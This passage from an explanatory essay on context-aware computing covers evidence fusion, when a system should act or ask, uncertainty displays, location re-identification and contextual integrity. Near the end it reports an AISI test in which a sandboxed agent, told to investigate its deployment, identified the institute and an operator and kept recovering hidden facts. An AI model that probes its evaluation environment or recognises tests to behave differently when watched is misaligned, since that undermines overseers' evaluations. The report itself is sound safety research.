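4. The new odds are 0.25 × 18 × 1/6 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%.

The badge alone would have given an estimate of 82%. Adding the diary doesn't reverse the conclusion, but it lowers the estimate enough that a careful system might do better to ask, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

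Metadata, such as a reading's age, determines how much weight the reading should get. If the badge sighting is forty minutes old, the likelihood ratio should be much closer to 1, because the person may have moved since. With a ratio of 3 instead of 18, the probability falls to about 11%.

The simple multiplication is valid only if each source adds independent evidence. Suppose the building also has an electronic board that shows where people are, using entries copied from the badge system. A program that treats the board as a third independent source multiplies by 18 again, which raises the odds from 0.75 to 13.5 and the probability from 43% to 93% without any new information. A record of each reading's source would let the program detect that the board repeats the badge data.

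Fogarty and colleagues faced the same problem because someone on the telephone is usually also talking. One of their programs, a naive Bayes classifier, multiplies evidence in this way and treats every feature as separate. They therefore used one method of choosing features that looked for those that predicted the answer well but didn't duplicate one another.

Dey and Häkkilä (2008), in *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, observed that combining sources often creates uncertainty that the application must handle. They listed fusing sources and handling uncertainty among the problems that general-purpose toolkits had not yet solved. Few designers have measured how strongly a diary entry supports an inference (its likelihood ratio), which is one attraction of letting a language model weigh the evidence.

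Combining programs also doesn't help much when they all share the same weakness. Among the five programs that Ravi and colleagues combined, when one program in a pair made a mistake, the other made the same mistake about half the time. On a new person, the combination scored 65.3%, while the best single program scored 64%. All five had trained on one person's movements, so no way of counting their votes could make up for the missing examples of how other people move.

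## What should a system do when its picture may be wrong?

Suppose a call comes in for Roy Want, and a system that has weighed his badge against his diary estimates a 43% chance that he is in the meeting room. It can put the call through, hold it or ask somebody. Bellotti and Edwards argued in 2001 that better sensors would not solve this problem, because some human aspects of context can be neither sensed nor inferred. A system can register that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not whether she trusts him or what she trusts him with. It can perhaps detect that people are talking, but it cannot distinguish a speech from an emotional outburst. Systems therefore have to defer to people without pestering them.

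Current software may be able to handle the outburst, even though software in 2001 could not. Trust is harder, because the manager may not know how far she trusts her assistant until he asks for the keys.

People could tell the system what it can't sense, but they rarely keep that information current. Bellotti and Edwards report that people are very poor at updating a record of their own state, even for something as settled as whose calls they will accept. *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users* attributes phones ringing in classes, meetings and films largely to forgotten settings. So the system usually has to guess, and its designer has to plan for wrong guesses.

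### A thermostat that shows its setting

An ordinary thermostat can measure a room's temperature but cannot determine whether the room is too hot. A woman who has just come back from a jog may find her usual setting stifling. The thermostat leaves that judgement to her and displays its target temperature. If the target is reasonable but the room is sweltering, she can work out that the air conditioner is faulty.

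Bellotti and Edwards then imagine the same thermostat in an unknown place, or without a display. It would control the temperature as well as before, but she could no longer tell a fault from a bad setting. They thought the Context Toolkit risked the same problem. Its widgets and interpreters do the sensing and inferring, and the application receives only the result, so it can't show users how that result was reached. This matters little when a program displays where something is, but more when conference software shares people's notes automatically. Users might want to know whether it connects them by infrared, which needs a clear line of sight, or by radio, which reaches anyone nearby. A programmer who works only with ready-made components may be unable to tell them.

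Bellotti and Edwards asked for intelligibility and accountability. Intelligibility means that a system can show people what it has inferred, which evidence it used, and what it is doing as a result. Accountability means that when a system passes one person's actions on to others, people can see who did what. At Apple, one program played a sound whenever somebody opened the public folders on a colleague's hard disk. The owners had shared these folders voluntarily, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers looked through them.

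They turned the two properties into four principles:

1. Tell users what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation.
2. Give feedback, both before an action ("What will happen if I do this?") and after it ("What have I done?").
3. Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, particularly when they share restricted information.
4. Give people control over actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

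Programmers later addressed much of the objection to the toolkit. Newberger and Dey added a component that lets users monitor and control an application, and a further toolkit generates explanations automatically. Lim and Dey, in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, used that toolkit to build Laksa, which tells family, friends and colleagues whether someone is available. Laksa judges this from the person's location, movement, surrounding sounds, ringer setting and calendar, and from who is asking. A user who asks why it has inferred "Office" sees a map with two overlapping circles, one for the estimated position and one for the area marked as the office.

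Explaining the sound readings took more work. Lim and Dey renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and drew a pan flute to represent the range of pitches. They then took participants around a university campus, told them about incidents such as a phone ringing loudly in the library, and asked them to use Laksa to find out what had happened. Some participants struggled because they lacked the background knowledge. Users may therefore not understand a system's explanation of its inference, even if the explanation is complete and correct.

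### Five questions that a screen usually answers

Desktop users rarely wonder whether the computer is responding to them, because the cursor moves when they move the mouse. In *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, Bellotti, Back and colleagues observed that the screen, keyboard and mouse had solved many such problems, and that many came back when designers replaced these devices with sensors. They drew on studies of how people manage conversations to list five questions that a user has to be able to answer.

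| Question | Usual answer on a desktop computer | What can go wrong with sensors |
|---|---|---|
| **Address:** How do I address this device and not another? | Use its keyboard or mouse | A driver's ordinary talk sets off a voice-operated car phone |
| **Attention:** How do I know it is ready and attending? | A flashing cursor | A conference system records when people come and go, with no sign that it is doing so |
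| **Action:** How do I tell it what to do, and to what? | Menus and icons | Users have no obvious gesture for an abstract command such as "save" |
| **Alignment:** How do I know it is doing the right thing? | Text appears, an icon moves | Users can't detect a mistake |
| **Accident:** How do I avoid or undo mistakes? | Cancel, undo | Users can't get back to the earlier state |

The car that locked Tom out did badly on at least two of these, attention and accident.

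A simple device can show people that a system is attending to them. The research laboratory EuroPARC put a monitor next to each camera in its public areas, and people who saw themselves on the screen could tell that the camera was on. But the monitor did not show who was watching at the other end.

### Acting, asking or waiting

A designer also has to decide when the system should act. Bellotti and Edwards matched the response to the amount of doubt. If the system is only slightly unsure what the person wants, it can act, as long as the person can easily correct it. If the doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation. If it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. They thought that most of Microsoft Word's automatic corrections were probably right, and that the feature infuriated people mainly because the wrong ones were so hard to stop or reverse.

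Their rule leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had given a rule that includes it. He used the rule in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scans each email when the user opens it and estimates the probability that the user wants to arrange a meeting. LookOut can then fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

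Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the system may act or not, and the user may want the action or not. The rule is easier to follow if doing nothing counts as zero. Let b be the gain from a right action, c the harm from a wrong one, and p the probability that the action is right. Then:

Expected value of acting = p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only when:

p > c ÷ (c + b)

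If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, then c = 9 and b = 1, and the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. A system that is right 80% of the time would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 per action, so its users would be better off if it did nothing.

The same rule can justify acting when the system is probably wrong. Only 28% of the drowsiness detector's alarms were right, but an alarm would still be worthwhile if waking a drowsy driver did more than about two and a half times as much good as a false alarm did harm.

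Asking first gives a third option. Suppose that a question costs the user k in time and attention, and that the user always answers it correctly. The system then acts only when the action is right, so the expected value of asking is p × b − k. With k = 0.2, and b and c as before:

| Probability that the action is right | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.0 | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |
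| 50% | −4.0 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 | Act |

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above k ÷ b, which is 20% here, and better than acting when p is below 1 − k ÷ c, or about 98%. As k rises, these two limits move closer together until they meet at k = bc ÷ (b + c) = 0.9. When k is higher than this, asking is never the best option.

Phone calls are an awkward case for this rule. If a phone vibrates in a meeting so that its owner can choose whether to let it ring, the vibration has already interrupted them, so k is nearly as large as c. People may also ignore the prompt, as the administrators in Fogarty and colleagues' study sometimes did during calls and visits.

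Designers can change how much harm a mistake does, as well as estimate it. Horvitz recommends doing less when the system is unsure. When LookOut cannot work out which day an email refers to, it opens the calendar at the relevant week and leaves the rest to the user. An undo button also reduces c, the harm of a wrong action. If c falls from 9 to 1, the threshold for acting drops from 90% to 50%.

Questions are less disruptive when they are well timed. Horvitz found that several people spent longer on long emails before opening their calendars. LookOut therefore waits longer to make its offer when the message is longer. If the user doesn't reply, its animated assistant makes an apologetic gesture and disappears.

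The calculation needs a well-calibrated probability and a value for each outcome, and both are hard to get. A program that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time can keep acting when the expected harm outweighs the benefit. LookOut comes with default values for the outcomes, and users can change them or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz does not report whether people got more done with LookOut than without it, so the paper is better support for the rule's logic than for the program's usefulness.

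### Letting people settle the doubt

Mediation is a dialogue in which a person settles or corrects a system's uncertain inference. Jennifer Mankoff and colleagues built a toolkit for mediation, based on ways of correcting errors in ordinary interfaces. If a program can't tell whether someone has written "clock" or "dock", it can keep both readings until the writer picks one from a list or writes the word again.

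Dey and Mankoff applied the idea to sensed context, where it is harder to use. Someone who writes a word is looking at the screen when the software misreads it, but someone who walks past a sensor may not know that it registered anything, so the system has to get their attention before it can ask. For example, a display by the office door could show "Roy Want: in" and let him correct it as he passes. The designer would still have to decide whether to treat silence as agreement, which would save Want the trouble of answering, but he might not have looked at the display.

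Seamful design continuously shows people the limits of the sensing, so that they can allow for them without the system having to ask. In *Seamful ubiquity*, MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues trace the idea to Mark Weiser, who called seamlessness a misleading aim and wanted systems with "beautiful seams". A seam is a place where one part of a technology stops and another begins, such as the boundary between two mobile masts' coverage areas. Most people never want to know which mast their phone is using, but some phones could display it, and an owner with a weak signal could then walk towards a nearer one.

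MacColl and colleagues' system let some people walk around a physical space while others visited a digital version of it, and showed each visitor where the others were. Half of its ultrasonic position readings were accurate to within 0.52 metres and 95% to within 1.83 metres. Visitors on the screen therefore sometimes seemed to jump by up to two metres, and their companions could not tell what those visitors were looking at.

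MacColl and colleagues considered four ways to display such readings. A pessimistic display shows only what the system has established as correct, and an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct. A cautious display shows the uncertainty, for example by drawing an area instead of a dot. An opportunistic one uses the uncertainty, perhaps to make people stop and think. They had only begun to develop these displays and did not compare them. In their trials, visitors cleared up the confusion by talking to each other over an audio link.

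In *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, Erickson (2002) wanted the phone to let callers judge whether to interrupt. Someone calling Lee would hear that Lee had been motionless in a dim, quiet place for the last 45 minutes, and could then continue the call or leave a message. The phone would report its readings without trying to infer whether Lee was asleep or watching a film.

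This is a clever division of labour because the caller knows whether the call is about a borrowed umbrella or a burst pipe, which neither Lee nor Lee's phone can usually find out in advance. The question also doesn't interrupt anyone, because it goes to the caller, who is already paying attention to the call.

However, callers may be poor judges of other people's convenience. The strangers in Fogarty and colleagues' study often rated the administrators as more available than the administrators said they were, and a caller also has a motive to overestimate availability. The readings describe the phone rather than Lee, and "motionless in a dim place" would also fit a phone in a drawer. Every caller also learns something about Lee's evening from the message.

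### Control and explanations in experiments

In *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control away from the User?*, Barkhuus and Dey (2003) compared three ways of dividing decisions between a person and a mobile device. With personalisation, users specify in advance how a program should behave. With passive context-awareness, the program shows them new information about their situation and they decide what to do. With active context-awareness, the program changes its own behaviour. Participants preferred both kinds of context-awareness to personalisation, even though they felt less in control.

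Nova (2007), in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, quotes the two researchers' prediction that people who liked the active services at first "might become frustrated by their perceived lack of control" and turn them off. The researchers concluded that people accept a good deal of autonomy as long as a service is useful enough to make up for their limited control. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a designer predict which services will be useful enough. *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users* reports that people were willing to let a phone configure itself and did not feel that they had lost control. Perhaps a phone that goes silent for a meeting is useful enough, and easy enough to overrule, for people to accept it.

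Explanations might give people back some control if they improve understanding. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed over 200 participants examples of a system's decisions with automatically generated explanations, then asked them questions about how the system worked. People who learned why the system had done something understood it better and trusted it more. Explanations of why it had not done something else produced a poorer understanding than the "why" explanations. This is a problem because people often want an explanation when a system has failed to do what they expected.

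Lim and Dey suspected that explanations could do harm when a system was very unsure, and tested this on a location-aware and a sound-aware application in a large controlled study, *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications* (2011). Explanations improved people's impressions of an application when it was highly certain, and worsened them when it behaved appropriately but showed low certainty. For example, a user may be satisfied when a phone goes silent in a lecture, but less satisfied after learning that it was only 55% sure.

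This result gives manufacturers a reason to hide their systems' uncertainty, but it only reflects what people thought of the applications. After one good guess, the user trusted the phone more than its 55% accuracy justified. Muir, who studied the supervisors of automated systems, argued that people use a system best when their trust matches its reliability. By that standard, an explanation that lowers trust can be an improvement.

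### Does it help to show how sure the system is?

*Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence* (Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, 2005) measured trust by asking people whether they would check what a system had done. Fourteen students watched five-second videos of 30 everyday situations, such as sitting in a tram, buying chewing gum and attending a lecture. They imagined a phone that chooses its own ringing mode, and rated whether they would check its choice in each situation. Each situation appeared with the phone's confidence set at 50%, 70% and 90%. The students rated all 90 combinations twice, once with the confidence displayed and once without.

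Students were less inclined to check when the display showed 70% or 90%. The effect disappeared at 50%, which suggests that people who see no figure assume one above 50%. The situation affected checking much more than the display did, and students checked most where a wrong ring would matter most, such as in a lecture or a library. This fits Horvitz's rule, under which the threshold for leaving the phone alone rises with the harm of a mistake. But the study did not involve phones ringing in real lectures, and it did not measure whether the students would have been right to check less.

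An earlier experiment did measure performance. In *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications*, Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele briefly showed 24 students ten numbers between 1 and 20, then asked them to tick the ones they had seen. An imperfect memory aid marked some numbers in red as tips. Each marked number had a 60%, 75% or 90% chance of being correct, depending on the trial. Half the students gained two points for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. The other half gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

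Horvitz's rule shows why the quality of the tip should matter. For students who lost two points for a wrong tick and gained one for a correct one, the threshold was about 67%. If they didn't remember a marked number, they should have ticked it when the tip was 75% or 90% reliable, but not when it was 60% reliable. For the other students the threshold was 33%, so a marked number was always worth ticking.

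Students got more numbers right when the screen showed how reliable the tip was. The improvement was greatest with good tips and short viewing times, and in the group that lost more for mistakes. Showing the reliability had no clear overall effect on the number of wrong ticks. Some of the benefit may have come from having time to settle into one strategy, because the reliability stayed the same for a whole block of trials when the screen showed it but changed from trial to trial when the screen hid it. A second experiment, in which people packed small wireless sensors into a box, reproduced the main findings in a more realistic setting.

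*Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications* (Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues) found no such benefit. The researchers built software that fills in web forms on a phone with its owner's name, address and other details. Eighteen students each checked 20 completed forms for mistakes. On some forms, each of the seven fields was green, yellow or red to show how likely its entry was to be correct.

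When a form contained two errors, the students made mistakes on 11% of the forms without colours and 12% of the forms with them. They took 6.7 seconds on average with colours and 6.3 without. Many said they checked every field anyway and then went back to the red and yellow ones. Only five of the 18 preferred the colours, and four found them more disturbing than helpful.

All 18 students denied having paid attention to the colours, but their mistakes suggest that they did. They made six mistakes in 18 forms when one error was in a red field and the other in a green field, but only two when both errors were in green fields. Some of them found the red error but missed the green one. One possible explanation is that they stopped looking once they had found an error where the software had warned them, though the numbers are small.

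The students could check a form against their own name and address in about six seconds, so a confidence display could add little. In the memory experiment, the numbers were no longer on the screen, so students could use only the tip's reliability to judge how far to trust a red mark.

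## What did sensing context reveal about people?

The Active Badge's designers avoided permanent storage because people feared long-term monitoring. This precaution was sensible, but it depended on the laboratory's good intentions, because the sensors would have worked just as well with a permanent log.

A context-aware system usually collects more than it uses, because nobody can predict which readings it will need. A badge that sends a signal every 15 seconds sends 1,920 in an eight-hour day. Suppose Roy Want gets three calls that day and the software checks the previous five minutes of signals for each one. It then uses 60 signals, or about 3%. The other 97% show where he went while nobody was trying to reach him. A system that learns habits, such as the Nest thermostat, also has to keep some record of the past.

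### Finding a driver's home

Two weeks of location readings can be sensitive, even though a single reading rarely is. Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tested this on 172 drivers, all Microsoft staff or adult members of their families, who each left a GPS receiver on the dashboard for at least two weeks. In the test data, an arbitrary ID replaced each driver's name, a common safeguard called pseudonymity. Krumm then tried to identify the drivers using only software and free web services.

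He first estimated where each driver lived. The most accurate of his four methods took the median position of the car's last stop before 3 a.m. each day. He then searched an online phone directory for the name listed nearest to that point. In a separate test, he used a commercial mapping service to turn the estimated position into a street address.

| How the method guesses the home | Median error | Correct addresses | Correct names |
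|---|---|---|---|
| Last stop of the day | 60.7 m | 22 (12.8%) | 8 (4.7%) |
| Median position, weighted by time spent there | 66.6 m | 20 (11.6%) | 9 (5.2%) |
| Largest cluster of stops | 66.6 m | 19 (11.0%) | 9 (5.2%) |
| Position at the hours when people are usually home | 2,390.2 m | 6 (3.5%) | 2 (1.2%) |

Krumm correctly named only 5% of the drivers, in large part because of the directory. When Krumm looked up the drivers' real addresses, the directory listed the right name for only 33% of them, so even a perfect method of finding homes would have named only about 57 of the 172. An attacker with a better directory would name more drivers from the same GPS data. But an attacker who gets 172 names, of which nine are right, may not be able to tell which nine.

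Krumm also tested three ways of altering the data to protect the drivers, and counted how many home addresses he could still find. Deleting every point near the home kept the best method from finding any addresses only when the deleted circle had a radius of 2 kilometres. Rounding each position to a grid stopped all four methods once the grid lines were 5 kilometres apart. After he added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, three of the methods could still find one address.

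Adding noise to a car's location data does little to hide the driver's home, because the car keeps going back there. Random errors in different directions partly cancel out, so averaging one reading from each of 14 nights at home divides the typical error by √14, reducing 500 metres to about 130.

The three defences also differ in how much they harm legitimate uses. A traffic service can manage without the last few hundred metres of each journey, since it needs data from many drivers and has little use for data from quiet residential streets. Noise or rounding, however, could stop it from matching cars to roads at all. Krumm points out that his exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other kinds of location data, because they depend on how often the device records a position and how close together the homes are.

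### How few points single someone out

While Krumm looked for one especially revealing place, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, asked how many ordinary places and times it takes to distinguish one person from everybody else. They studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location hourly and only as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

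Four points can single out a record, but to name its owner, someone has to learn those points from another source, such as a shared lunch, a posted photograph or a receipt. A colleague of Roy Want could easily know four places he has been and when. If those points match only one record, the colleague can also see where he was for the rest of the 15 months.

Making the data coarser does little to stop people from being singled out. de Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would multiply the share of people whom four points single out by 10^(−1/10), or about 0.79, lowering it from 95% to roughly 75%. If the formula holds that far, halving the share would take data 2^10, or 1,024, times coarser.

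The 95% figure doesn't hold in every dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and further points raised this to only about 80%. A larger population doesn't remove the risk. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts it at 22% or more, using positions accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data treats 5% as the highest acceptable risk.

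The Register (2009) reported a study by Golle and Partridge, who found that a person's home and work locations, even if only approximate, are often enough together to identify them uniquely. In a city with a million workers living in 1,000 neighbourhoods of equal size, knowing where somebody lives leaves 1,000 candidates. If those 1,000 people work all over the city, also knowing the neighbourhood where the person works leaves about one. Real commuters cluster in business districts, so some people share their combination of neighbourhoods with several others and some share it with nobody.

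Readings from a phone can reveal where someone is even if they don't record location. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* examined the lists of nearby Wi-Fi routers that students' phones kept. The median student's phone had detected about 22,000 routers. Knowing the positions of 20 of them was enough to locate a student 90% of the time, and commercial services supply router positions on request. A rule that protects "location data" but allows anyone to collect lists of routers would therefore do very little to keep people's locations private.

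### What people choose to tell

The people in these studies often seemed unconcerned. Krumm easily persuaded 219 people to hand over two weeks of driving data for a 1-in-100 chance of winning a $200 music player, a chance worth $2 on average. Only 13 of the 62 people his team asked refused to let the data leave Microsoft. Krumm also cites interviews with 55 people in Finland who were not worried about location services, but most of them had not realised that anybody could locate them while they used one, so they could not sensibly judge the value of that data.

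People can learn, however. For *Exploring End User Preferences for Location Obfuscation*, Brush, Krumm and Scott collected two months of GPS data from 32 people in 12 households and showed them visualisations of it. The participants largely understood which of five ways of obscuring the data would address their privacy concerns.

*Location Disclosure to Social Relations* (Consolvo et al., 2005) examined how people respond when someone they know asks for their location. According to Kafura's lecture slides, *Location Disclosure* (2009), 16 adults spent two weeks answering hypothetical requests. Who was asking influenced their answers most. The reason for the request and how much detail would help also mattered a great deal, and what the participants were doing at the time seemed to have some effect.

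*Location Disculosure* (2005), a blog post about a study by Consolvo and colleagues, reports that participants either gave the most useful answer about their location or refused to answer. The researchers found no sign that people gave vague answers to protect their privacy. The most useful answer was often not the most precise. For example, a husband who asks whether his wife has left work can understand "on the train" immediately, but he would have to look up her coordinates. When participants refused, they seemed to be marking a social boundary.

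This is a problem for engineers, who had treated blurring location data as a general remedy. Blurring may suit data that goes to a company or a stranger, but a friend who asks "Where are you?" and gets only the name of a city also learns that the person is withholding a more exact answer. People still seem to share their location mainly where it is useful. *The psychology of why people share their smartphone location data* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of adults who most often shared theirs with romantic partners, to manage practical logistics.

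Answering hypothetical requests has no real consequences, so several of the same researchers then built a real service. In *Control, Deception, and Communication* (2005), Iachello, Smith and colleagues gave 11 people in Seattle phones with a program called Reno. The participants were members of two families with teenage children, and the children's friends. Over about two weeks, they sent 212 messages that disclosed a place or an activity. Reno could also reply automatically to chosen people or announce when its user arrived somewhere. Only three participants, none of them teenagers, turned on either feature. Most of the others said they didn't need automatic messages or weren't sure how they would work, and only one mentioned privacy.

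Iachello and colleagues expected a fair amount of lying but found three cases. One person answered "Driving" while still in the office, about to leave. Another answered "Running errands" twice, once while shopping online at home and once while buying Christmas presents, because the family would have asked who the presents were for. These cases made up 1.4% of disclosures, but teenagers may not have told the researchers everything, and most of them had a reason to be truthful because they needed their parents to know where to pick them up.

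The low count also doesn't show that people can do without the option. Participants wanted to be able to ignore a message or stretch the truth, and Iachello and colleagues recommend that designers support plausible deniability, so that the other person can't tell whether a silence or a vague answer was deliberate. A teenager who doesn't reply may be in class, out of range or annoyed with his mother. Unreliable sensing helps by supplying innocent explanations. A system that is more accurate, or that displays a confidence level, removes some of them.

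Two of the adults in the study suggested that employers could use Reno to follow their staff, and that employment contracts could require it. But most of the adults, possibly including these two, thought it inappropriate to spy on their children.

### Collecting less

Langheinrich (2001), in *Privacy by Design*, tried to turn the principles behind existing privacy laws into advice for builders of ubiquitous computing, and was open about where that advice would fail. His six principles were notice, choice and consent, anonymity or pseudonymity, proximity and locality, adequate security, and access and recourse.

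Notice is the easiest privacy protection to provide. A building could broadcast a list of the kinds of data it collects, and a visitor's phone could compare the list with its owner's preferences. Consent is much harder. Someone walking down a busy street might pass hundreds of devices and would soon tire of pressing "OK". Langheinrich also thought that asking for consent came "dangerously close to blackmailing" if the only alternative was to stay out of a public building. A building that tracks visitors to give them directions should therefore be able to stop tracking one visitor without turning off the service for everyone else.

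He also explained why changing pseudonyms may not help. Suppose an Active Badge switches to a new ID every five minutes. The log then shows one ID disappearing at a desk and another appearing there a moment later, so anyone who reads it can link the two. If fifty people in a crowded hall changed IDs at the same time, they would be much harder to follow.

Langheinrich proposed proximity and locality as substitutes for consent in places where asking for it was impractical. With proximity, a device records only while its owner is present, so a coffee cup with a microphone switches itself off when its owner leaves it in a colleague's office. With locality, information stays in the building where it was collected. Langheinrich compares this to a village, where everyone knows everyone's business but outsiders find it hard to learn. Locality keeps information from distant strangers but not from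 colleagues and neighbours, who may be the people someone wants to keep a secret from.

Processing data on the device is a stricter version of the same idea. Reno worked out the phone's position from nearby mobile masts but sent out only a name the phone's owner had chosen, such as "Home" or "School", or an activity. One teenager said he would give the same place several names and choose one depending on who asked. But the phone still held the settings, and he thought his parents might check it to make sure they were on the list for automatic replies.

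Langheinrich also draws on an older principle that data should be collected only for a well-defined purpose, limited to what is relevant to that purpose, and deleted afterwards. The principle rules out storing data "in advance". It works for Roy Want's telephone calls, whose purpose is clear. It works badly if Dourish was right that people settle what is relevant during the activity itself, because nobody can then list the relevant data beforehand. A designer who takes his argument seriously has a reason to record more in case it matters later, which the principle forbids.

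### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether gathering and passing on information fits the norms of the setting, rather than on how much is collected. "Context" here means a sphere of social life, such as medicine, education or friendship. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness loses no privacy, but does lose some if the doctor tells the patient's employer.

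Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters. They are the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves. Consent is one possible term. Others are confidentiality, a legal requirement, a sale, or reciprocity, as when two people can each see the other. Here are two flows from the same badge:

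| Parameter | Putting a call through | Checking attendance |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Roy Want, a member of staff | Roy Want, a member of staff |
| **Sender** | The laboratory's badge system | The laboratory's badge system |
| **Recipient** | The receptionist | His manager |
| **Type** | The room he is in now | When he arrived and left each day this month |
| **Transmission principle** | He may take the badge off, and nobody keeps a permanent record | His contract requires him to wear it |

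Both flows begin with the same infrared signal, so asking whether Want's location is "private" doesn't distinguish them. They differ in three of the five parameters. If the first column describes what staff had come to expect, the flow in the second column breaches that expectation.

A rule against every new flow of information would also block useful ones, such as telling a fire officer which rooms are still occupied. So Nissenbaum also asks whose interests a new flow serves, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But public health officials may still need to know about a patient's infectious disease, even if the patient objects.

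*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls contextual integrity perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded researchers in law and computer science, and cites a review that found no dissenters among the computer scientists who discuss it. American state privacy laws, however, still rely mostly on notice and choice.

However, the five parameters leave out what the recipient does with the information. A manager could look up Want's current room to bring him a parcel or to catch him away from his desk, and all five parameters would be the same. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter and is beginning to convince her. She also favours established norms by default, and accepts that critics may call this naive because powerful people may have established them.

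Inference causes more trouble. Nissenbaum describes how analysts derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones, as the American retailer Target did when it used purchases to identify pregnant customers. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy should apply however a company learned it. Companies tend to assume instead that if they may hold purchase records, they may hold anything they infer from them. She adds that there may even be a case for restricting the purchase records themselves because of what companies can learn from them.

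Data at the bottom of the chain, such as mouse clicks, motion-detector signals and bare GPS coordinates, have no everyday meaning. People have norms about who may know where they live, but not about a pair of numbers that a dashboard receiver stored at 11 p.m. Nissenbaum concedes that her theory's norms don't cover such data at all. Most context-aware systems collect these data first, and Krumm needed nothing else to find the drivers' homes.

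### Agents that read

An AI agent may learn about people from their emails, calendars and files, which have the everyday meaning that bare coordinates lack. The agent then has to decide how much of that information to share with each person. Suppose Roy Want has an agent that answers his email, and a client proposes a meeting on Tuesday at ten. The agent finds "Dentist" in his diary. It needs that entry to answer correctly, but it only has to tell the client that he isn't free on Tuesday morning. If his wife had asked, the dentist might have been the useful part of the answer.

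Ordinary access controls can't make this distinction because they only determine whether the agent may open the diary. The agent still has to choose what to pass on, and contextual integrity offers five questions to ask about each fact. To answer them, the agent needs to know who supplied the fact and on what terms. If something a colleague said in confidence and a public announcement both reach the context window as unlabelled text, the agent has to guess from the wording which one it may repeat.

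Text also reveals more than its writer means to disclose. Krumm recalls that the internet company AOL once released its users' searches with a number in place of each name, and that a reporter identified user 4417749 from the searches alone. A person had to read the searches to do that. Krumm had to automate his own attack because it covered so many drivers, and software in 2007 could cluster coordinates but couldn't follow up a clue in text, such as a remark about a school play. A language model can find such clues and combine them with others, so the labour of reading protects people much less than it did.

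The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried a similar exercise on itself. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how AISI researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software safely. At first they blocked all outside network access except to the language models it needed. They told the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

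OpenClaw identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of an employee operating it. It also worked out part of the institute's computing infrastructure and an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research. After each round, the researchers removed or hid more information, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same facts. Removing even more might not have kept the test secret because, as AISI notes, an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

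The experiment shows how much an agent can assemble from details that specialists had overlooked or thought harmless. It doesn't show how often agents investigate their operators unasked, because the researchers had told this one to look. The specialists tested AI systems for a living and were trying to hide, and most companies that deploy an agent will have taken less care.

In AISI's experiment, the operator's name was a leak, but in ordinary use the same name would help an agent avoid taking orders from the wrong person. An agent that has to decide whether Alice may approve a payment needs to know her job, her spending limit and perhaps whether she is on leave. Giving the agent more context therefore also means recording more information about Alice.

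One compromise is to give the agent a conclusion but withhold the evidence, as Reno sent "Home" instead of a mast's identity. A company's personnel system could tell the agent that Alice may approve payments of up to £5,000 without disclosing her contract or sick leave. The agent then can't tell that the entry is two years old, or that Alice changed departments in March. Adding the date of the last update would help with the first problem and reveal almost nothing more about Alice, but detecting the second would require another fact about her.

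## Have language models removed the causes of the old failures?

An agent with an outdated record of Alice's job lacks a fact, but Erickson blamed the failures of his day mainly on machines' lack of common sense. Language models can now explain why a speakerphone should not broadcast a muttered insult. Since 2025, researchers have tested the limits of that ability when models get information about the situation from sensors, or when users leave out part of what they want.

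### Deciding when to help

*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that offers help without being asked. It collects video and sound from smart glasses and earphones, and notifications from the user's phone. One model describes the video in words and another transcribes speech. A language model combines these descriptions with a short profile of the user and rates the need for help from 1 to 5. If the rating is 3 or higher, it calls tools. For example, if the user has just missed a bus, it can check the timetable and consider a taxi.

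The benchmark has 1,000 everyday situations and 20 tools. Annotators wrote 200 examples and checked others that language models generated. The last column below shows how often the model called a tool with the right details, such as the correct destination, once it had chosen the right tools.

| Model | Right about whether to help | Right tool details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the user's profile | 83.3% | 52.9% |
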